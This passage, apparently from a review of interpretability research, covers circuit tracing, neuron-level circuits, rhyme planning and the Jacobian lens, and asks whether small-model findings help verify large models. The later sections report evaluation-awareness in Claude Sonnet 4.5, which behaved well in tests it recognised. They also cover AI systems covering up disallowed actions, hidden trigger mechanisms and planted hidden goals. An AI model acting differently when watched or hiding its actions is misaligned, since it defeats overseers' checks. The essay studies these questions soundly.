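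Error terms can also hide the computation. When a prompt asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led Haiku to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though the model may give an answer because something else switched a feature off.

Each graph describes only one prompt, which is the most serious limit for comparing models. The circuits in GPT-2 small describe a whole task, but two prompts for the same task can activate different features in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made this worse by dividing concepts more finely. A difference between two models' graphs could therefore come from the prompt or the transcoder instead of the models.

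The researchers tried to get around this by calculating the weights between features directly, without reference to any prompt. This worked well for addition, but elsewhere many of the largest weights connected features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Explaining where heads attend

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the query position and at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

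score = Σ a(i) · a(j) · m(i, j), plus bias and error terms,

where a(i) is the activation of feature *i* at the query position, a(j) is that of feature *j* at the key position, and m(i, j) is how strongly the head matches the two. Listing the largest terms shows why the head gave that position a high score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

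In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers recovered both steps of induction. One set of heads carries information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, giving "Sally" a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature so that these heads could not match on it, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

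On a second prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the same heads used two kinds of match at once. One is literal and pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", as in a two-layer model. The other pairs features for the names of aunts and uncles. This is good evidence that the motif carries over to a production model, where it also works with concepts, as Olsson and colleagues had suggested. However, the computation involves many heads, and Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of them to change the answer. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

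They also explained a step missing from an earlier graph of how Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French. A few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". These heads attend to the adjective partly because the current position carries a feature for opposites. Suppressing that feature made Haiku give synonyms of "petit" instead. The feature resembles a function vector because it represents the task rather than the answer.

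The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so for this extension Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single layer of attention. But these features no longer replace the MLPs, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions, and error terms still hid parts of the computation.

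### Tracing neurons instead

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They report that transcoder features outperformed raw neurons on all their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reply that this comparison was unfair because it discarded all neurons below a threshold instead of tracing them with the same method.

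Arora and colleagues tested neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement, using four kinds of sentence. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-ranked, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour.

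These circuits were about as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the result. Two choices made the difference:

- Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons". Using the activations inside the MLP made circuits about 100 times smaller.
- Relevance patching, which needs one backward pass, ranked neurons better than integrated gradients, which needed ten.

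The connections are much less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. The comparison also used sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons would match the method used on Haiku.

They came closer to that in a second experiment, which repeated the state-capital study in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the Dallas question, automatic tracing selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that matched those in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made it name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say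 a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This suggests that two unrelated models use the same steps, even though the researchers described them in different units. The agreement is somewhat less striking because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and chose fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons. Working without a transcoder removes the error terms, but their method still freezes attention when it calculates influences, so it does not explain why heads attend where they do.

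### How readable are neurons in large models?

Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes a broader case for neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" because the two can have different functions. The October 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B used these poles as its units and found one main function for about 90 per cent of them. Much larger models, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

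Work from 2023 had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, and in a one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to both better tools and modern models. If the models account for much of it, early work on small models misled researchers about neurons in large ones. But the percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts.

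A technical companion published in November 2026 gives more systematic evidence. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. A model given written descriptions of the neurons could also write text that activated them more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

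inneratom-ai points out that the 7.8 per cent leaves out a "shared expert", a set of neurons that is active on every token. With those included, the share is about 18 per cent. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

Even if that claim is right, finding readable neurons is not enough to trace a circuit. Tigges and colleagues traced what drives individual neurons and how later neurons respond, but a circuit would have to join many such links from the prompt to the answer, including the attention heads that move information between positions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

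Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of a model and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers may therefore not need a new dictionary for each layer, which could make the links easier to follow. All of this work on neurons used models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is unknown whether the techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished architectures, such as Claude.

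## Do large models have mechanisms that small models lack?

None of the four best-known candidates is clearly a mechanism that only large models have. In one case, the small models that lack the mechanism also fail the task. In two others, there is little or no evidence about whether small models have the mechanism. The strongest candidate is planning a rhyme before writing the line, but results from studies of open models differ on how large a model has to be to do it.

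### What would show that a mechanism is new

If researchers find a mechanism in a large model and know of no counterpart in a small one, there are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Small models can't do the task | They have no working mechanism to compare, though they may have parts of one |
| Small models do the task in another way | The mechanism depends on size, or on something that varies with size |
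| Nobody has looked in small models | Nothing yet |

Good evidence for a new mechanism in a large model requires a small model from the same family that does the task well but responds differently from the large one to the same causal test. The smaller Chinchilla models could not provide this comparison for multiple-choice questions because they failed the task.

A mechanism that no small model has may still combine known motifs in a new way. For example, Llama-3-70B tracks beliefs using lookbacks, which, like induction, consist of matching and copying by attention. To show that a mechanism is new in a stronger sense, researchers would have to find a step in it that no known motif performs.

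### Following an abstract rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models continue a pattern made of random tokens. Each prompt has two complete examples and an unfinished one:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the rule were ABB, it would be "ixe". The tokens are unrelated in meaning, and the last example shares no tokens with the first two, so copying what followed an earlier token doesn't help. Llama-3.1-70B was 95 per cent accurate on such prompts.

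Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages:

1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the last item of each example attend to the matching item before it. They pass on where that item stands in the example but not what it is, which amounts to labelling the last item A or B.
2. **Induction.** In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each example and predict the next label.
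3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has this label in the unfinished example and copy it.

They tested the first two stages by patching between two prompts that have the same answer but different rules. One follows ABA and ends with "ks, ixe", and the other follows ABB and ends with "ixe, ks". Both should continue with "ks", so patching a component that holds the literal answer would change nothing. Patching a component that holds the label should make the model answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Patches at the last items of the examples had this effect in early layers, and patches at the end of the prompt had it in middle layers. To test retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example. This patch had the expected effect in later layers.

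Ablation supported the account. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. The labels are not perfectly abstract, though, because the outputs of the first two types of head also contain some information about the particular tokens.

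Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, scores for the two types correlated at only 0.11. Symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.86 with function vector scores, so Yang and colleagues regard symbolic induction heads and function vector heads as essentially the same set. This partly explains how function vector heads derive a representation of the task from examples, at least for rules like these. The abstraction heads label each example separately, and the symbolic induction heads combine the results.

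The word "induction" fits these heads only loosely. An ordinary induction head matches on the preceding token, so a symbolic version might match on the preceding label. Yang and colleagues tested four-item rules such as ABCB and found that the heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position within its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding label (0.33 and 0.29).

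### Does the rule mechanism need a large model?

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on 12 more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate when given ten examples, and all had the three types of head in the expected order. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-2 as the exception. Its four versions, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters, did the task poorly. They had heads that passed the tests for the second and third stages, but few abstraction heads for ABA rules and none for ABB rules.

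So the small models that lack the mechanism are also the ones that can't do the task. Size may not be the reason they lack it. Gemma-2 2B is not much larger than GPT-2 XL, but it is five years newer and its developers trained it on far more text. Yang and colleagues leave open whether model size or training data size matters.

Very small models can learn something similar if their training requires it. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained small models on sequences that followed abstract templates. Even a two-layer model learned a template and applied it correctly, using what they call an "abstraction head". This makes it unlikely that learning abstract rules requires billions of parameters, though it doesn't establish that the two-layer model has the same three stages as Llama-3.1-70B.

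Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the circuit is missing. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The circuit was already working when accuracy was still low. With only one example in the prompt, patching in activations from a prompt with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. In GPT-2, however, low accuracy is not the only evidence that the circuit is missing, because the patching tests also found few abstraction heads.

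Two of the three stages resemble parts of GPT-2 small's name circuit. Abstraction heads pass on the position of an earlier match, as its duplicate-token heads do, and retrieval heads copy a token that other heads have selected, as its name movers do. The mechanism in larger models therefore looks like a new arrangement of mostly familiar parts, and GPT-2 may have some of those parts without connecting them for this task. Nobody has tested this directly by checking whether the same heads take part in both circuits.

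Llama-3.1-70B also goes through the same three stages when it completes analogies between strings of letters or between words. For analogies about synonyms and antonyms, however, the heads that matter are largely different. Even within one model, the algorithm carries over between tasks better than the individual heads do.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Inserting a feature for "green" could make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. However, *Planning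 or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of their poems.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They argue that being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model is planning. For example, a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would not be planning, even though one could predict its later outputs from its activations.

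They first tested the shortest possible plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" and not "a", because "accountant" comes next. The results for five Qwen3 models changed gradually with size:

| Model size | Writes "an" when it should | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes | Far fewer active when the model gets it wrong |
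| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active, whether or not it gets it right |

Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, raising the features to five times their normal activation made it much better at choosing "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Much of the effect passed through other features, including some for saying "a" or "an".

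The smaller models often compute the answer but don't use it in time to choose the word before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog remained, yet wrote "are 1 dog" instead of "is 1 dog". Their connection from the answer back to the preceding word is too weak. The features involved appear to be the model's ordinary features for the planned word, with no special role in planning. So in this task, larger models seem to strengthen a mechanism that is already partly present at 4 billion parameters.

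### How large must a model be to plan a couplet?

Planning a whole line is harder. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines to rhyme with. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, while the smaller ones failed. The models often identified a suitable rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning in their circuits.

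*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on size. The study trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict the rhyming word, and measured how much better they did at the line break than at the first token of the second line. A model that stores a plan at the line break should show a clear gap. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models did, and the gap was not distinguishable from zero for models with up to 8 billion parameters. A probe can't show that the model uses the information, but the comparison within families makes it less likely that differences in training data explain the result.

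In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with a simpler intervention. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with one sound and did the same for another sound. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token of a new first line, either the last word or the line break after it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

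The method changed the rhyme in nearly all of the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The exceptions were the models that already rhymed worst. The researchers also removed the last word from the second lines each model had written and asked the model to complete each one without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. They concluded that planning is universal and begins at about 1 billion parameters.

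Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues looked for a rhyme sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found a particular word. Steering the last word of the first line may also just change the sound the model later uses to choose a rhyme, and a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would respond to that too. The changes in the middle of the second line are better evidence of planning, because a last-moment choice could not affect words the model has already written.

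*Planning or Improvisation?* tested small open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters, in a way closer to the experiment on Haiku. It used cross-layer transcoders to insert features for rhyming words at the line break, which had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. Inserting a feature just before a word almost always changed that word, but the effect had disappeared six words later. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme only when they write it. However, the models could have planned the rhyme in a form that the transcoders don't capture, and the study includes no large model for comparison.

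Based on these studies, rhyming is the best candidate for a task that small and large models do differently. Small models can write some rhymes with no detectable plan for the rhyming word at the line break, and such plans become more common as models get larger. But small models also rhyme less reliably, and no study has applied the same causal test to a small model and to Haiku. The models may differ only in how early and how strongly they represent the coming word, without any new component in the larger ones.

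### Counting characters to break a line

To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to put each line break in the right place. This is difficult because the model receives tokens of different lengths rather than individual characters. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens, work out the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues reported that a Claude model represents position in the line on a curved surface in its activation space.

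Smaller models also represent quantities as curves, such as the circles in one-layer addition networks and the helix in GPT-J. If line-break counting involves something new, it is more likely to be in how the model uses the curve, for example to compare the current line length with the allowed width. The finding in Claude doesn't cover how small models place line breaks, so it doesn't show that they lack this ability. A fair comparison would first check whether models such as those in the Pythia family can break lines at the right width, then look for the same curve in the ones that can.

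### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* made the much broader claim that a small set of word-like representations carries most of a large model's silent reasoning, while much more processing goes on without it. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. The claim about mechanism doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, and the paper takes no position on that.

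They found these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. It starts from the question of what a change in the residual stream at one layer would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For each layer *l*, the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t,

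where h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*. To read an activation *h*, they calculate

softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to produce. Unlike Geva and colleagues' direct readouts from GPT-2 XL, the method corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer. Averaging over many prompts separates a general disposition to say "spider" from the effect an activation happens to have in one context.

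Each word has its own direction at each layer. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the activations that a few of these directions can form. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations. The readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they just show the next word.

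### Testing whether the model reasons with these words

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method often fails, perhaps partly because it covers only single-token concepts.

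To check whether this small part of the activations is special, the researchers built representations of the unspoken concept without using the lens. They then split each one into the part inside the J-space and everything else:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space, 10–15% of the variance | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

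The last row is the most informative. It suggests that the rest of the representation affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The lens provides more evidence of rhyme planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote a line ending in "coming fight", and "fight" had appeared in the lens at the start of that line. Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme influenced an earlier word, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

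Line breaks provide the clearest contrast between processing inside and outside the J-space. The researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, then gave the model three different tasks on the same kind of text:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
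| Say how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | F | S |

When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens. It still broke lines correctly, so it must have tracked the length in some other form and converted it into words only when a question required it. The results were similar across 11 passages.

### What ablating the J-space does

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the ablation would not simply prevent it from answering. The ablation changed the model's predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text than in two-step questions, where the heaviest ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

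In a wider set of tasks, the heaviest ablation barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or answers copied from a passage. But its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation. The ablated model did much better on mathematical problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, as one would expect if written steps can replace internal ones.

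The division between silent reasoning and automatic processing is less clear than these examples suggest. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose among given options or copy from the prompt, so the ablation may partly harm its ability to produce words it hasn't been given. The results on written-out mathematics count against this explanation, but only partly, because many of the words in a solution come from the problem. The ablation also harmed answers to trivia questions, although the researchers elsewhere class one-step factual recall as automatic. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

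### Do small models have a workspace too?

The researchers say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size, or whether small models have one at all. Their main tests used Claude models, the smallest of which was Haiku 4.5. Swaps succeeded less often in Haiku, which might mean that its workspace is less reliable or that the lens captures it less well. When told to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models tended to have the concept in the J-space more often. These are differences of degree between production models, and we can't tell from them what happens in models with 1 billion parameters.

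The J-space appears even in a model trained only to predict text, so training a model to act as an assistant is not what creates it. Small models learn from the same objective and could develop something similar. Jacobian lens readouts are already public for some open models, but showing that a small model has a similar structure would also require evidence that its reasoning depends on the words in the readout.

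Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model to test. Arora and colleagues showed that it answers the Dallas question by way of "Texas" neurons, so it does at least one kind of silent two-step reasoning. Researchers could repeat the J-space swaps and ablations on Llama with such questions, and then on smaller models that still answer them correctly. If the swaps failed in a small model that reasons in two steps, that would be much better evidence of a difference in mechanism than any comparison so far.

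## What partial transfer means for checking what a large model is doing

Researchers study circuits partly in the hope that people could check a large model by looking inside it, instead of relying only on how it behaves in tests. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with the long-term aim of reverse engineering models well enough to judge their "fitness for purpose". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also expect that understanding mechanisms will help people monitor and control AI systems.

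The argument that small-model circuits contribute to this has four premises:

1. Researchers understand a mechanism in a small model.
2. The same algorithm runs in the large model.
3. The algorithm still governs the large model's behaviour on prompts that nobody tested.
4. The behaviours that matter for safety are built from such mechanisms.

If all four are true, work on small models helps to verify large ones. The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

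### From the small model to the large one

Researchers understand a few small-model mechanisms well, such as the two-head induction circuit. Their account of GPT-2 small's name circuit is less complete, but it was good enough for Merullo and colleagues to predict the effect of an intervention in GPT-2 medium.

Whether a large model uses the same algorithm as a small one depends on the task. The main links of the name circuit reappear in larger Pythia models, but few-shot learning seems to rely on different attention heads as models grow. Nobody can yet predict whether the algorithm for a new task will carry over, so researchers have to test each large model they care about.

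Small-model work can suggest which experiments to run on a large model, and this seems useful because testing a known hypothesis is much easier than finding one. The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla took many months of manual work, and a good guess about its steps would presumably have shortened the search. But the evidence about the large model still comes only from experiments on the large model.

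### Prompts that nobody tested

The description of GPT-2 small's name circuit failed when sentences repeated both names, and Chinchilla's letter heads worked less well with unfamiliar labels. Those changes to the input were harmless, but safety checks often concern changes made with bad intent, such as a user's attempt to get around a restriction.

Goel and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of their multiple-choice questions correctly under normal conditions. Under "harm pressure", where the question appears in a harmful context, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing between two options would give. Someone who had checked Haiku's answer selection heads only on ordinary questions would have had no warning of the drop.

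However, because Goel and colleagues knew about those heads, they could ask whether the heads still do their usual job under harm pressure. They also restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Similarly, GPT-2 small's name circuit needed extra connections for the altered sentences, but no new heads. A circuit found on ordinary prompts may therefore be a good starting point for explaining a failure, even if researchers could not have used it to predict the failure.

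### Behaviours that matter for safety

Most known circuits in small models produce a single token, such as a name or a verb. The behaviours that worry safety researchers include deceiving users, recognising tests and covering up disallowed actions. Small models can't do most of these things competently, so there are no small-model circuits to transfer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of written reasoning.

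The best reply is that complicated behaviour may consist of long chains of simple mechanisms. Haiku's answer selection heads, for example, seem to do a more general job on ordinary text. Some safety-relevant behaviour also depends on something surprisingly easy to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic researchers then subtracted from the model's activations a direction that represents awareness of being evaluated, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

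This intervention supports the premise only weakly. It shows that researchers can find a relevant concept and use it to change behaviour, but they didn't need a circuit to do so, and the result doesn't show how the model uses the concept. The DeepMind team also mentions that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to uncover, though the team doubts that this happened here.

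The team's general impression is that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Successful interpretability work has mostly dealt with the legible structure. If this impression is right, it matters a great deal whether a dangerous behaviour depends on the legible structure or on the heuristics, and no study described here establishes which.

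### Why a circuit can't prove that nothing else is there

A safety check often has to establish that something is absent. For example, a company might want to know that no hidden mechanism makes its model give wrong answers when a certain phrase appears. Finding a circuit shows that one mechanism is present, but it doesn't rule out others.

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 on every ordinary prompt for some task, and a circuit on its own reaches 3.2, or 80 per cent. Suppose also that the model has a second mechanism, outside the circuit, which reverses the answer when a trigger phrase appears, so that the logit difference becomes −4.0. The circuit ignores the phrase. All of these numbers are invented:

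| Test set | Full model, average | Circuit, average | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary prompts | 4.000 | 3.200 | 80.0% |
| 999 ordinary prompts and one with the trigger | 3.992 | 3.200 | 80.2% |

The circuit's score rises slightly when the test set includes a prompt that the circuit gets completely wrong, because that prompt lowers the full model's average. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a random test set of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

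The missing 20 per cent could consist of many small contributions to the same computation or of a second mechanism, and the faithfulness score would be the same in either case. Even a circuit with 100 per cent faithfulness could leave out a mechanism whose trigger is absent from the test prompts, because a mechanism that is inactive on those prompts doesn't affect the score.

Scores for features can mislead in a similar way. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This is easy to miss because the loss rises only slightly. Even if an autoencoder captured just half of a model's features, or a tenth, the loss might rise by only a fraction of a unit. Nanda agreed in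 a reply, but noted that it is hard to convert loss into compute and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

Researchers can prove that some very small models never behave in a certain way, because they can test every input. The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. So even if a large model uses the same algorithm as a toy model, researchers can't test it on every input.

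Sampling gives a much weaker guarantee. If a model behaves well on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of prompts of that kind. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. The estimate also comes only from the model's outputs, so knowing the circuit doesn't improve it.

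A defender of circuit analysis can fairly answer that no other method can prove that a mechanism is absent either, and that a check only has to provide some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search is to find a mechanism that exists. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden mechanism, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 5 per cent for a search that detects half of such mechanisms, and to about 1 per cent for one that detects nine in ten. Researchers could learn what to look for by studying small models, though this would mainly help them find mechanisms that resemble known ones.

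Researchers can test how often a search finds hidden mechanisms by planting one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an exercise in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. The DeepMind team considers this great work but a flawed test, because the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A success rate from such exercises may not apply to a goal that a model developed on its own.

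### How two leading teams have acted

Google DeepMind's team explained on 1 December 2025 why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. The team gives three main reasons:

- Models are far more capable, so researchers can now study questions that used to be hypothetical.
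- Ambitious reverse engineering, by the team and by others, has made disappointing progress.
- Existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most.

Some of the disappointment came from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. They still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal representation of whether it knows facts about a person.

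Earlier that year, Nanda, who leads the team, had said in a podcast interview that he did not see a realistic world in which people understand models well enough to give "robust guarantees" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". The team takes a milder position in writing. It can't rule out that ambitious goals would succeed with more time and investment, and it doesn't ask others to stop pursuing them.

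A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly been working long-term to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Someone has to investigate what the model was "thinking" in such cases, and Lindsey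 considers this a natural question for interpretability.

DeepMind's researchers favour simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey says that method is becoming less reliable, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

Neither change of priority shows that circuits fail to transfer. The DeepMind team distrusts results from toy models and remarks that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well, but these are judgements about what to work on, and they aren't based on a comparison of circuits across model sizes. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the urgency of present problems. A team could believe that every small-model circuit reappears in Claude and still decide that investigating a recent incident matters more.

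Some researchers think the shift is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that major scientific breakthroughs can rarely be planned from their expected benefits, citing Newton and Darwin. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. The team also counts correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, a test that most of the better circuit studies would pass.

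### The case that full understanding is closer

Cammarata disagrees most clearly with this pessimism. After Goodfire's audits of neurons in large models, he concludes that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared. He imagines AI agents running large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits to test explanations of them.

He also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1, an image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behaved the same way, a small model would be something like a low-resolution map of a large one. That would be a more useful kind of transfer than a list of matching heads, but nobody has shown it.

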